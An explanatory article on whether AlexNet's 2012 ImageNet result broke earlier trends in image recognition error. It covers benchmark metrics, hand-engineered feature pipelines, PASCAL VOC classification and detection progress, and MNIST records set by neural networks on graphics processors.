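# Image recognition error rates before and after the 2012 ImageNet result

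## What was being measured, and what would count as a trend break?

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in a yearly contest for programs that label photographs. It missed the right label on 16.4% of the test images, while the best program from any other team missed it on 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team in the contest had switched to networks of the same kind.

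The contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which began in 2010. Its main task was image classification, which meant naming the kind of object in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, paid crowd workers to vote on whether each one contained the object in question, and settled on 1,000 categories. Some categories were very narrow, and from 2012 on, 120 were breeds of dog.

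Entrants used about 1.2 million labelled training images to fit their programs. They then ran the programs on test images (150,000 in 2010, 100,000 in later years) whose labels the organisers withheld, and sent in the answers for scoring. The test images had to be new because a program with millions of adjustable numbers can do well on its training images just by memorising them. A fixed set of test images with a scoring rule is called a benchmark.

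### The scores

Each ILSVRC photograph carries one official label, even when it contains several objects, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph with the label "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake, yet it does not match the label. The organisers therefore let each program name five categories per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched. The share of images on which all five miss is the top-5 error. Write C<sub>i</sub> for the official label of image i, and let d<sub>ij</sub> be 0 if the program's j-th guess equals C<sub>i</sub> and 1 if it does not. Over N test images,

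$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j=1,\dots,5} d_{ij}$$

Suppose a program's guesses for the strawberry photograph are, from most to least confident, apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and pomegranate. The five values of d are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their minimum is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. Top-1 error looks at the first guess alone, and by that measure the same answer is a mistake. (Five labels picked at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%, a score that one entry in 2014 actually received.)

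Top-1 and top-5 error differ greatly. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, also reports results on the 2010 images. The abstract on the conference's page gives 39.7% top-1 and 18.9% top-5 error, while another copy of the abstract gives 37.5% and 17.0%. In both versions the top-5 figure is less than half the top-1 figure, so comparing one system's top-1 error with another's top-5 error would suggest a large fall where there was none. The ILSVRC organisers also tried a measure that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error only.

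The test set has 100,000 images, so the random choice of photographs hardly affects the error rate. Russakovsky and colleagues redrew the test set at random thousands of times and found 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.04% to 16.80% for AlexNet and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up. Wrong labels also matter little. A check of 1,500 test images found five, or 0.3%, so even a perfect program would have an error rate of roughly that much. Neither problem casts much doubt on the size of the gap between the two leading entries in 2012. People make many more errors than a perfect program would. One annotator who had practised on 500 images had an error rate of 5.1%, and a second who had practised on 100 had an error rate of 12.0%.

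ILSVRC began only two years before AlexNet, so a longer record has to come from PASCAL VOC, an older yearly contest with 20 object categories and a different score. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes it as twenty separate yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a car. For each category, the program gives every test image a confidence, and the organisers sort the images from most to least confident. At each point in the list, precision is the share of images so far that contain the object, and recall is the share of all images containing the object that have appeared so far. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall rises.

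If a program ranks four photographs and the two that contain cars come first and third, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2 at the first car photograph. At the second, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. The average precision is the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all categories. It rises as programs improve, and subtracting it from 100% does not give the share of images that a program got wrong, so VOC and ILSVRC figures cannot be plotted on the same axis.

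Comparisons within VOC also need care. Until 2009 the organisers sampled precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, which would change the 0.83 above to 0.85; from 2010 they used every point. Up to 2008 they also issued a new set of images each year. From 2009 they kept the old images and added to them, so later methods can be compared on the same photographs.

### Two ways to build a recogniser

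The winning entries in ILSVRC 2010 and 2011 were both feature pipelines. In a feature pipeline, people decide in advance what to measure in a photograph, such as how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes within each small patch. Software condenses these measurements into a long list of numbers, and a classifier turns the list into a label. The training images mainly affect the classifier. If the measurements miss something that distinguishes a wolf from a husky, the classifier cannot recover it, and somebody has to think of a better measurement. Feature pipelines were still winning elsewhere in 2012. According to Everingham and colleagues, that year's best VOC classification entry added some refinements to a fairly standard pipeline, which counted recurring small patterns in different regions of the image.

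A convolutional network starts from the pixels. Its first layer slides many small filters, each a grid of adjustable numbers, across the image and records how strongly each filter matches at each place. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on until a final layer gives every category a score. Training adjusts the filters in all the layers together to reduce mistakes on the training images. AlexNet had five convolutional layers and 60 million adjustable numbers in all. Its designers chose the number and arrangement of the layers but did not specify edges, fur or wheels as features to measure. Russakovsky and colleagues credit the large training set, an efficient implementation and graphics processors with making "multi-stage hand-tuned pipelines" unnecessary.

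### Three error scales

How large a fall in error looks depends on the scale used to plot it. The raw scale plots the error percentage. The logarithmic scale plots its logarithm, so equal distances represent equal proportional cuts; in base 2, one unit is one halving. The reciprocal scale plots one divided by the error, which is the average number of images a program labels per mistake. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology, uses all three scales.

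| Fall in error | Raw scale (percentage points) | Logarithmic scale (halvings) | Reciprocal scale (extra images per mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 49% | 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 1 | 50 |

Reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% and reducing it from 2% to 1% are equal improvements on the raw scale. On the logarithmic scale the second is about 34 times the first, and on the reciprocal scale it is 1,225 times the first. AI Impacts argues that the first ought to be easier, and so considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more likely than the raw percentage to change at a steady pace.

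That is a good reason to distrust the raw scale, on which any steady decline must eventually fall below zero, but it does not help much in choosing between the other two. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) offer some support for the logarithm. They find that many measures of AI progress, including machine learning benchmarks, have grown exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods, and constant exponential change is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Any single benchmark could still behave differently.

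The choice of scale matters most when the record is short. If the best error on a benchmark is 40% in the first year and 32% in the second, a straight line through those two points gives 24% in the third year on the raw scale, 25.6% on the logarithmic scale and 26.7% on the reciprocal scale. These forecasts are close, but by the sixth year they are 0%, 13.1% and 17.8%.

Now suppose the third year's result is 16%. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures such a jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. In the group's example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in 5, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Applied to the imaginary benchmark, the method puts the 16% result 1 year ahead of schedule on the raw scale,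 about 2 years ahead on the logarithmic scale and 4 years ahead on the reciprocal scale, so the choice of scale alone can change the answer by a factor of four.

### Three readings of a sudden drop

Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 "a turning point", and in the same paper describe the winning scores from 2010 to 2014 as "a steady reduction of error every year". Both can be true, because "turning point" refers to methods, and a steady reduction only requires each year's error to be lower than the last. Neither shows whether the rate of progress changed. "Trend break" is a loose term for any departure from an earlier trend, so it helps to distinguish three things that could each produce a sharp drop in a single year.

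One possibility is that AlexNet brought several years of progress at once, and the field then went on improving about as fast as before. The error rates after 2012 would then run parallel to the earlier trend line, but below it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collects cases from many technologies, includes a roughly similar case, the record for the highest temperature at which any material superconducts. Niobium nitride put that record 14 years ahead of trend in 1941, but AI Impacts places the marked change in the rate of progress in 1987.

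A trend can also change slope, meaning that yearly gains become larger and stay larger, with or without a jump at the start. For example, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled car. AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years' progress when it treats all the land speed records as one linear trend, but it finds four such jumps when it splits them into several trends. The airspeed record shows both a jump and a change of slope. One flight in 1956 was 19 years ahead of trend, and average yearly growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

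Only results from after 2012 can distinguish a change of slope from a jump, and one more good year is not enough. AI Impacts generally waits for two surprises in a row before it treats a faster pace as a new trend. Whether the pace has changed also depends on the error scale. If error on the imaginary benchmark falls from 16% to 12% in the fourth year, progress has slowed on the raw scale (4 points, compared with 8 per year before the jump), sped up a little on the logarithmic scale (a 25% cut, compared with 20%) and more than tripled on the reciprocal scale.

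On the third reading, 2012 was a conspicuous point on an acceleration that had already begun. This would require yearly gains that were already growing before AlexNet, and a 2012 result close to the continuation of that accelerating trend. Afterwards, the gains should keep growing for a time, with no return to the old pace. Warship sizes show how an accelerating curve can account for apparent jumps. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts counts eleven jumps in one measure of the size of Royal Navy ships and six in another. But if the assumed trend is a certain hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential, neither measure has a jump of even ten years' progress. This is a reason for caution, because a flexible enough curve can be fitted to almost any surprise after the fact.

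A table of winners can also hide acceleration, because it records only the best entry each year. Suppose the best pipeline starts with an error of 30% and improves by 2 points a year, while neural networks start at 50% and cut their error by 30% a year. If both enter every contest, the winning error over four years is 30%, 28%, 24.5% and 17.2%, and the trend visibly bends. If nobody enters a network until the fourth year, the winning error is 30%, 28%, 26% and 17.2%, which looks like a jump even though both methods improved steadily.

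ILSVRC alone cannot rule out an earlier acceleration. It had only two contests before AlexNet, which give one yearly gain, and it takes at least two to see whether gains were growing. For this reason, AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". Evidence of an earlier acceleration has to come from older benchmarks and from neural networks tested before one first won ILSVRC.

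## How did hand-engineered pipelines work, and how fast were they improving?

For about a decade before 2012, most progress in object recognition relied on SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed methods for summarising the brightness changes in a small patch of an image. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) opens by noting this reliance. Other researchers spent years improving how programs used the measurements, and their rate of progress is the trend that AlexNet either broke or continued.

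### One photograph, step by step

The typical pipeline of the time took an image, such as a photograph of a bicycle 480 pixels wide and 360 high, and in its middle step condensed local measurements of it into one long list. Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011) call this step the encoding in *The devil is in the details*.

The local measurements are usually SIFT descriptors (the name stands for scale-invariant feature transform), one for each small patch. At every pixel in the patch, let a be the horizontal difference in brightness, between the neighbours to the right and left, and b the vertical difference, between the neighbours above and below. The strength m and direction θ of the change there are

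$$m=\sqrt{a^2+b^2},\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{b}{a}$$

If the horizontal difference is 30 and the vertical difference is 40, the strength is 50 and the direction is 53 degrees. The program divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and adds up the strengths in each cell in eight direction bins, spaced 45 degrees apart. Because 53 degrees falls between two bins, 41 of the 50 units go into the 45-degree bin and 9 into the 90-degree bin. (The full method also shares them among neighbouring cells and gives less weight to points far from the centre.) Sixteen cells with eight bins each make 128 numbers.

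The program then scales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to 1, which cancels any change in contrast. It caps each number at 0.2, so that a few strong edges cannot dominate, and scales again. Brightening the whole patch by a constant has no effect, because the calculation uses only differences in brightness. The cap and the grid size were both chosen by experiment. Finer grids distinguished patches better up to a point, then became too sensitive to small distortions.

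SIFT originally described only distinctive points in an image. Chatfield and colleagues instead compute SIFT descriptors on a dense grid, every two to five pixels, for patches of four sizes. If we ignore the borders, a spacing of three pixels gives 160 × 120 × 4 = 76,800 descriptors for the bicycle photograph, or nearly ten million numbers.

A larger photograph would produce more, while the classifier needs a list of fixed length. The oldest solution is to count "visual words". Before any classification, software takes a large sample of descriptors x<sub>i</sub> from the training images and looks for K centres μ<sub>1</sub>, …, μ<sub>K</sub> that make the sum of squared distances

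$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{q_i}\rVert^2$$

as small as it can, where q<sub>i</sub> is the number of the centre assigned to x<sub>i</sub>. The usual procedure, k-means, assigns every descriptor to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats. Each centre is one visual word. The program replaces every descriptor in the bicycle photograph with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. With 25,000 words, the photograph becomes 25,000 counts.

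This discards a lot of information. If each descriptor were one number instead of 128, and the vocabulary had two words, at 2 and 8, then a photograph with the descriptors 1, 3, 9 and 9 and another with 2, 2, 8 and 8 would both contain each word twice. The classifier could not tell them apart.

Sparse coding loses less by writing each descriptor as a weighted sum of a few words. A descriptor of 4, for example, is two-thirds of the word at 2 plus one-third of the word at 8. If the columns of a matrix B are the words, the standard version chooses the weights α to minimise

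$$\lVert x-B\alpha\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_1$$

where the second term is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, a penalty that drives most of them to zero. Locality-constrained linear coding (LLC), a relative from 2010, uses only the nearest words, five in Chatfield and colleagues' tests, and makes the weights add up to 1. For each word, the program then keeps the largest weight that any descriptor in the image gave it.

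Fisher vectors record how the descriptors near each word differ from it. They replace the centres with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Cloud k has a mean μ<sub>k</sub>, a spread σ<sub>k</sub> in each dimension and a share π<sub>k</sub> of all descriptors. Let q<sub>ik</sub> be the probability that descriptor x<sub>i</sub> came from cloud k. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the mean of that cloud is

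$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{ik}\,\frac{x_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

with the division done separately in each dimension. It points in the direction in which the cloud would have to move to fit this particular photograph better. Rescaling it, so that wide and narrow or common and rare clouds count on similar terms, gives the part of the Fisher vector that belongs to the means:

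$$u_k=\frac{1}{N\sqrt{\pi_k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{ik}\,\frac{x_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A companion term, v<sub>k</sub>, uses squared differences to record whether the descriptors are more or less spread out than the cloud:

$$v_k=\frac{1}{N\sqrt{2\pi_k}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{ik}\left[\left(\frac{x_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2-1\right]$$

Suppose two clouds have equal shares and a spread of 1, and are centred at 2 and 8. For the descriptors 1, 3, 9 and 9, u is 0 for the lower cloud and 0.71 for the upper, and v is 0 for both. For 2, 2, 8 and 8, u is 0 for both clouds and v is −0.5 for both. The two photographs with identical word counts now have different encodings. Chatfield and colleagues shorten each SIFT descriptor from 128 numbers to 80 and use 256 clouds, so their Fisher vector has 2 × 80 × 256 = 40,960 entries.

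The encoding so far doesn't record where in the photograph a pattern occurred, so wheels at the bottom and wheels at the top would be encoded the same way. A spatial pyramid restores some of the layout by encoding the whole image, encoding parts of it separately, and joining the results end to end. For PASCAL VOC, Chatfield and colleagues used the whole image, three horizontal stripes and four quarters. These eight regions bring the Fisher vector to 327,680 numbers.

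The last step is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each entry of the list f by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score w · f + b for "bicycle", and a separate machine does the same for every other category. Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot f_i+b)\big)$$

where y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if training image i contains a bicycle and −1 if it does not. The sum penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The term in front keeps the weights small, and C, which researchers tune on held-out images, sets the balance between the two.

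| Step | What people chose | What software fitted to images | Category labels used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | Grid, directions, cap, spacing | Nothing | No |
| Encoding | Type of encoding, number of words or clouds | Positions of the words or clouds | No |
| Spatial pyramid | Regions | Nothing | No |
| Support vector machine | Form of the classifier, scaling of its input | Weights | Yes |

The software learned the visual words from data, but without labels indicating which photographs contained bicycles. Chatfield and colleagues cite three works from 2006 to 2010 in which researchers also used labels to learn the encoding and reported better classification.

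### How much did better encodings add?

New encodings appeared so often from 2005 to 2012 that a researcher who helped compare them in 2011 later described the period, in a lecture for Qualcomm, as "an industrial production of encodings". Each came with a higher score, but the papers also differed in how densely they sampled SIFT and how they trained the classifier, and some omitted details that mattered. For the 2011 comparison, Chatfield and colleagues therefore reran the tests with different encodings but the same descriptors and type of classifier.

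Chatfield and colleagues used the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and an older benchmark, Caltech-101, which has 101 kinds of object and a background category. Caltech-101 scores depend heavily on the protocol. They drew 30 training images and up to 30 test images per category at random, did this three times, and averaged the accuracy over the categories. Their scores are not comparable with scores obtained using 15 training images per category, and even with 30, the random draw moved most results by half a point or more.

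| Encoding | Introduced | Caltech-101 accuracy (30 training images per category) | VOC 2007 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of visual words, with spatial pyramid | 2003–2006 | 74.4% | 55.3% |
| Kernel codebook (each descriptor shared among nearby words) | 2008 | 75.9% | 56.3% |
| LLC | 2010 | 77.0% | 57.3% |
| Super vector (similar to Fisher, without the squared differences) | 2010 | not tested | 58.2% |
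| Improved Fisher vector | 2010 | 77.8% | 61.7% |

The Caltech-101 column shows the error for each encoding at its best vocabulary size. In the four years from the spatial pyramid to the improved Fisher vector, better encodings reduced the error on this benchmark from 25.6% to 22.2%. This is a relative cut of 13%, or about a fifth of the way to halving the error on the logarithmic scale. On VOC 2007, better encodings raised mAP by 6.4 points, and more than half of that gain came from moving from LLC to Fisher vectors.

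This progress is slow, but it reflects changes to only one part of the pipeline, the encoding. The word counts in the top row benefit from dense sampling and a well-chosen classifier, so a real system from 2006 could well have done worse. The published scores of successive systems would also reflect improvements to the other parts, so they would probably rise faster.

"Everything else" turns out to be large. These are some of the other changes Chatfield and colleagues tried on VOC 2007:

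| Change | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|
| Scale LLC vectors by their squares instead of their absolute values (4,000 words) | 36.1% | 53.8% |
| Replace the plain linear comparison of word counts with a chi-squared one (4,000 words) | 46.5% | 53.4% |
| Enlarge the LLC vocabulary from 4,000 to 25,000 words | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| Add mirror images of the training photographs (LLC, 25,000 words) | 57.3% | 59.7% |
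| Compute SIFT every 2 pixels instead of every 5 (word counts, 25,000 words) | 53.9% | 56.1% |

A poor choice of scaling lowered the score by nearly three times as much as the whole advance from word counts to Fisher vectors raised it. Nobody would have published the resulting 36.1%, but two papers could differ in the smaller changes in the table without anyone noticing. Mirroring the training photographs, which needs no new idea about vision, raised the score more than switching from word counts to LLC did.

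Such details could reverse a ranking. In the original papers, super vectors scored 64% on VOC 2007 and improved Fisher vectors 58.3%, a gap of nearly six points. When Chatfield and colleagues ran both, Fisher vectors led by 3.5 points. The inventors of super vectors told them that the 64% had depended on modifications missing from the paper. The new Fisher result was 3.4 points higher than the published one, and one known difference was that the original had sampled SIFT every 16 pixels and the new test every 3. The Qualcomm lecture presents its scores as a comparison "on an equal footing", but its 59.7% for LLC matches the run with mirrored training images, an advantage the other encodings did not have.

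A published gain of one or two points in a year is therefore weak evidence of a better method, since it could as easily come from denser sampling or a larger vocabulary. This makes the yearly rate of improvement before 2012 uncertain by at least one or two points. However, no single ordinary detail in the table is large enough to explain the ten-point gap in 2012.

Better encodings also took longer to compute. Counting words took about half a second per photograph, Fisher vectors about 9 seconds and LLC about 20. A Fisher vector occupied about 1.26 megabytes, and Chatfield and colleagues could not keep the encoded training images in memory even for these small benchmarks. At that size and speed, Fisher vectors for the 1.2 million ILSVRC training images would fill about 1.5 terabytes and take one processor four months to compute. Compression and faster code could reduce both figures, but more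 training data would still require more storage and computing time.

### Classification on PASCAL VOC

The yearly PASCAL VOC contest avoids some of these problems because the organisers computed the scores rather than the entrants. Scores from its first years still can't be compared directly. The contest had 4 categories in 2005, 10 in 2006 and 20 in 2007 and 2008, with a new dataset every year, according to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge* by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues. A change in scores between two of those years could reflect a change in the difficulty of the photographs or categories.

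The organisers began keeping the old images in 2009, and every entry from then on included answers for the 2009 test images. In their retrospective, Everingham and colleagues rescored all the entries from 2009 to 2012 on that common set. This removes differences in the test photographs but not in the training data, which grew from 7,054 images in 2009 to 10,103 in 2010 and 11,540 in 2011, an increase of 64% over the two years. Only the step from 2011 to 2012 compares methods alone, because the training set for classification and detection stayed the same.

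On the common test images, the highest classification mAP rose gradually over the four contests. The best score in each of the 20 categories was higher in 2012 than in 2009, although some fell in between. The 2012 winner, from the National University of Singapore and its partners, beat the winning entries of 2011 in every category except potted plants, without any additional training images. Its 20 category scores average 82.2%, and the next best team's average 74.3%, so a feature pipeline could still lead its rivals by almost eight points in the year AlexNet appeared.

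The 20-point gap between that 82.2% and the 61.7% that Chatfield and colleagues measured a year earlier is not a reliable measure of how much pipelines improved. The photographs were different, the formula for average precision had changed, and the contest entry combined many more components than a single encoding with a single kind of descriptor.

From 2007 to 2012, classification pipelines improved partly by incorporating other pipelines. In 2007 the dominant method counted visual words and trained a support vector machine on the counts. The 2009 winner let several visual words represent each descriptor. The 2010 winner added the output of a program that searches for objects at particular places in the image. The 2012 winner used such a program to refine its spatial pyramid, and also split categories into sub-types, such as different kinds of chair.

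Everingham and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores of all the 2012 entries, and it beat the best single entry in 17 of the 20 categories. The average gain was 3.6 points, and the gain for potted plants was 13. The entries evidently made different mistakes, so a team could have expected a better score in 2013 just by combining existing methods.

### Detection, and whether it had stalled

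Detection is harder than classification because the program must draw a box around each object as well as name it. If B<sub>p</sub> is the predicted box and B<sub>gt</sub> the true one, the organisers count the prediction as correct only if

$$\frac{\text{area}(B_p\cap B_{gt})}{\text{area}(B_p\cup B_{gt})}>0.5$$

A box of the right size, 100 pixels square, passes if it is 20 pixels too far left (a ratio of 0.67) but fails at 40 pixels (0.43). Five boxes around the same dog count as one correct detection and four false ones. Mean average precision then works as it does for classification, but with boxes instead of photographs.

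The reference method from 2008 to 2012 was the deformable part model (DPM). It uses HOG, short for histogram of oriented gradients, which summarises brightness changes in blocks much as SIFT does. A coarse template covers the whole object, and finer templates cover its parts. The program slides the coarse template across the image at many sizes and lets each part move a little to find its best match. If the coarse template is at position p<sub>0</sub>, the score is

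$$F_0\cdot\phi(p_0)+\sum_{j}\max_{p_j}\big[F_j\cdot\phi(p_j)-d_j(p_j,p_0)\big]+b$$

where φ(p) is the HOG description at position p, F<sub>0</sub> and F<sub>j</sub> are the templates, and d<sub>j</sub> is a penalty for moving part j away from its usual place. Suppose a wheel template scores 0.7 in the usual place and 0.9 slightly lower down, where the penalty is 0.3. The program keeps the wheel in its usual place, because 0.7 is more than 0.6.

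HOG was designed by hand, but the templates and penalties were learned from images with labelled boxes. The parts weren't labelled, so training also had to locate them. Teams led by Pedro Felzenszwalb, the method's main developer, were joint winners in 2008 and 2009, and many others built on the code they released. Course slides from the University of Washington describe DPM as the state-of-the-art detector of 2012.

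The table shows the best detection result in each contest alongside the number of training images. The results come from a chart in University of Pittsburgh lecture slides, which credit the chart to Girshick and colleagues. The image counts come from Everingham and colleagues.

| Year | Best detection mAP on that year's test set | Change in points | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% | – | – |
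| 2008 | 23% | +6 | 4,332 |
| 2009 | 28% | +5 | 7,054 |
| 2010 | 37% | +9 | 10,103 |
| 2011 | 41% | +4 | 11,540 |
| 2012 | 41% | 0 | 11,540 |

Girshick and colleagues wrote that "progress has been slow during 2010-2012", with small gains from combining systems and from minor variants of successful methods. Ross Girshick was well placed to judge, since he had worked on DPM and was part of Oxford's detection entry in 2012. But he and his co-authors were also introducing R-CNN, a rival method based on a convolutional network, and slow progress elsewhere made it look better. Their claim needs a firmer check than the yearly winners' scores, because the test images changed from contest to contest. The formula for average precision also changed between 2009 and 2010, where the table has its largest gain.

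Slides from the University of Washington (2014) list version 5 of DPM at 33.7% on VOC 2007 and 29.6% on VOC 2010, which suggests that those changes lowered scores by about four points. If other detectors lost a similar amount, the winners' rise from 17% to 37% understates the real progress between 2007 and 2010.

Results on the 2007 test images alone also show a rapid rise. The 2007 winner scored 17%. The web page *Detection datasets results* lists the 2010 journal version of DPM at 29.0%, and version 5, which the Washington slides date to 2011, reached 33.7%. These later figures may be somewhat inflated, because the organisers had released the correct answers for the 2007 test images, and Everingham and colleagues report some evidence that researchers were using them to choose their settings. The organisers withheld the answers from 2008 on for this reason. Even so, a gain of 12 points in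 three years and nearly 17 in four is far more than tuning is likely to explain.

The 2010 test images are the better check on progress after 2010. The winner of that year's contest scored 37%. When Girshick and colleagues published their results, the leading method on the VOC leaderboard was SegDPM, which combined part models with a program that outlines objects. It scored 40.4% on the same images. That is a gain of about 3.4 points in roughly three years, or little more than one point a year, after a period in which the winning score had risen by six or seven.

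Hand-engineered detectors also gained almost nothing on the VOC 2012 test images in the year after the 2012 contest, whose winner averaged 40.9%. The R-CNN paper reports a score of 53.3%, more than 30% better in relative terms than the previous best, which must therefore have been at most 41.0%.

Progress looks slightly better on Everingham and colleagues' common test set, the 2009 images. The highest detection mAP rose gradually through 2012, as did the best score in most categories, though the trend was weaker than in classification. The leading detectors of 2012 also confused one kind of object with another less often than those of 2009, and a larger share of their errors came from mistaking background for objects. "Slow" therefore accurately describes progress in detection after 2010. "Plateaued", the word in the R-CNN paper's abstract, fits 2011 to 2013 but overstates the slowdown from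 2010 to 2011.

Part of the slowdown may have come from the benchmark's training set, which grew by 63% in 2009, 43% in 2010, 14% in 2011 and not at all in 2012. Gains in detection also shrank after 2010, and some of the earlier gains may have come from the added examples. Four contests are too few to establish this, and classification kept improving in 2012 although the training data had not changed. In segmentation, where the program assigns every pixel to a category, the best accuracy rose every year at what Everingham and colleagues call "a steady and significant pace". However, the segmentation training set grew by more than 30% between the last two contests.

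Everingham and colleagues regard the loss of variety in methods as the biggest risk of running a contest like this one, because slightly improving last year's winner is a good strategy, while a new method may lose before it has had time to mature. The segmentation competition had twelve entries in 2009, with perhaps the broadest mix of methods of any year. Only three organisations took part in 2012, and the organisers suspected that newcomers with original ideas could no longer compete with the refined older methods. Slow improvement under those conditions could mean that hand-designed features were near their limit, or that few people were entering anything else.

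The classification record is a better baseline for judging AlexNet than the detection record, because classification was also the main task in ILSVRC. Detection scores were almost flat by 2012, so nearly any improvement would look like many years of progress by comparison. Classification pipelines were still improving, and the 2012 VOC winner improved on earlier results with no new data. It is much harder to tell whether the yearly gains in classification were growing or shrinking, because the comparable record has only three year-to-year changes, two of them coincided with more training data, and ordinary differences in implementation can change a score by as much as a year's progress.

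## Were neural networks already gaining on image benchmarks before October 2012?

While feature pipelines were winning PASCAL VOC, neural networks were setting records on benchmarks with smaller and simpler images. Of these benchmarks, MNIST has the longest history of results. Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced this set of handwritten digits in 1998. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing one digit in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. A program gives one answer per image, so the scores are top-1 errors.

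### Fourteen years of handwritten digits

| Date | Method | MNIST error |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | LeCun's convolutional networks | 0.7–0.8% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network trained on distorted digits | 0.40% |
| 2006 | Convolutional network with unsupervised pretraining | 0.39% |
| March 2010 | Plain deep network | 0.35% |
| March 2011 | Committee of 7 plain deep networks | 0.31% |
| 2011 | Committee of convolutional networks | 0.27% |
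| February 2012 | Committee of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% |

The 1998 figures are from a 2017 blog post by Sarah Constantin, who took them from LeCun's website. The others are from papers by Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. Their own networks produced the results in the last four rows.

Support vector machines were the main competition for neural networks in this period. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes a general trend towards increasingly complex variants of them, including hybrids with neural networks. These usually beat plain networks, which have no convolutional layers. In 2002 a support vector machine by Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reached an error rate of 0.56%, ahead of LeCun's 1998 networks. The best plain network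 in 2003 had an error rate of 0.70%, but a convolutional network regained the record that year with 0.40%, so neural networks led on this benchmark well before 2010.

The record error began falling faster in 2010. On the logarithmic scale, it fell by 0.16 to 0.2 halvings a year from 1998 to 2003, by less than 0.04 halvings in total over the next six years, and then by 0.76 halvings in about two years. Constantin concluded from nearly the same figures that progress was levelling off, because the error took five years to halve and much longer to halve again. Her checkpoints were five years apart, so they don't show that almost all of the second halving took place between 2010 and 2012. She later replotted six image benchmarks on a logarithmic scale and found rising trends, with the possible exception of MNIST.

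MNIST, however, is a poor measure of the trend because so few errors were left. The improvement from 0.40% to 0.39% amounted to one more test image classified correctly. The 2012 committee made 23 mistakes, with an uncertainty of about 5 if such counts vary by about their square root. Many of those 23 digits had broken strokes or wrong labels, and people get about 0.2% wrong. Researchers had also been using the same 10,000 test digits for fourteen years.

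### Why the pace changed

The network that set the 2010 record was a simple type trained with an old method, but it was very large for its time, with five hidden layers and 12 million adjustable numbers. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics processor. The group estimated that this processor sped up the main calculations by a factor of 40, so an ordinary processor would have needed about half a year.

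A network this large could easily have memorised 60,000 digits. To prevent this, the program rotated, stretched and warped every digit slightly differently on each pass through the training set, so the network was rarely trained on the same image twice. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, measured how much this helped seven smaller networks. The networks' error rates were between 1.72% and 1.91% when trained on the original digits, and between 0.62% and 0.72% when trained on distorted ones. The warping technique dated from 2003, but it was practical for large networks only on a fast computer.

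In their 2010 paper, Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress might matter more than progress in algorithms, and estimated that computing power per euro had grown by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. Faster hardware could have contributed to the acceleration, but it doesn't explain the timing by itself, since computers were also getting faster from 2003 to 2009, when the MNIST record hardly moved. A more specific possible cause is the 2007 release of CUDA, a general programming language for graphics processors. Before that, programmers had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Some of the acceleration may therefore have been a one-off gain from moving old methods to a new kind of chip.

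The group then moved convolutional networks to graphics processors too. Their networks alternated convolution with max-pooling, which divides a layer's output into small squares and keeps only the largest number from each. If four neighbouring responses to a filter are 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, the next layer receives 0.7, wherever in the square it occurred. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts and reduces calculation.

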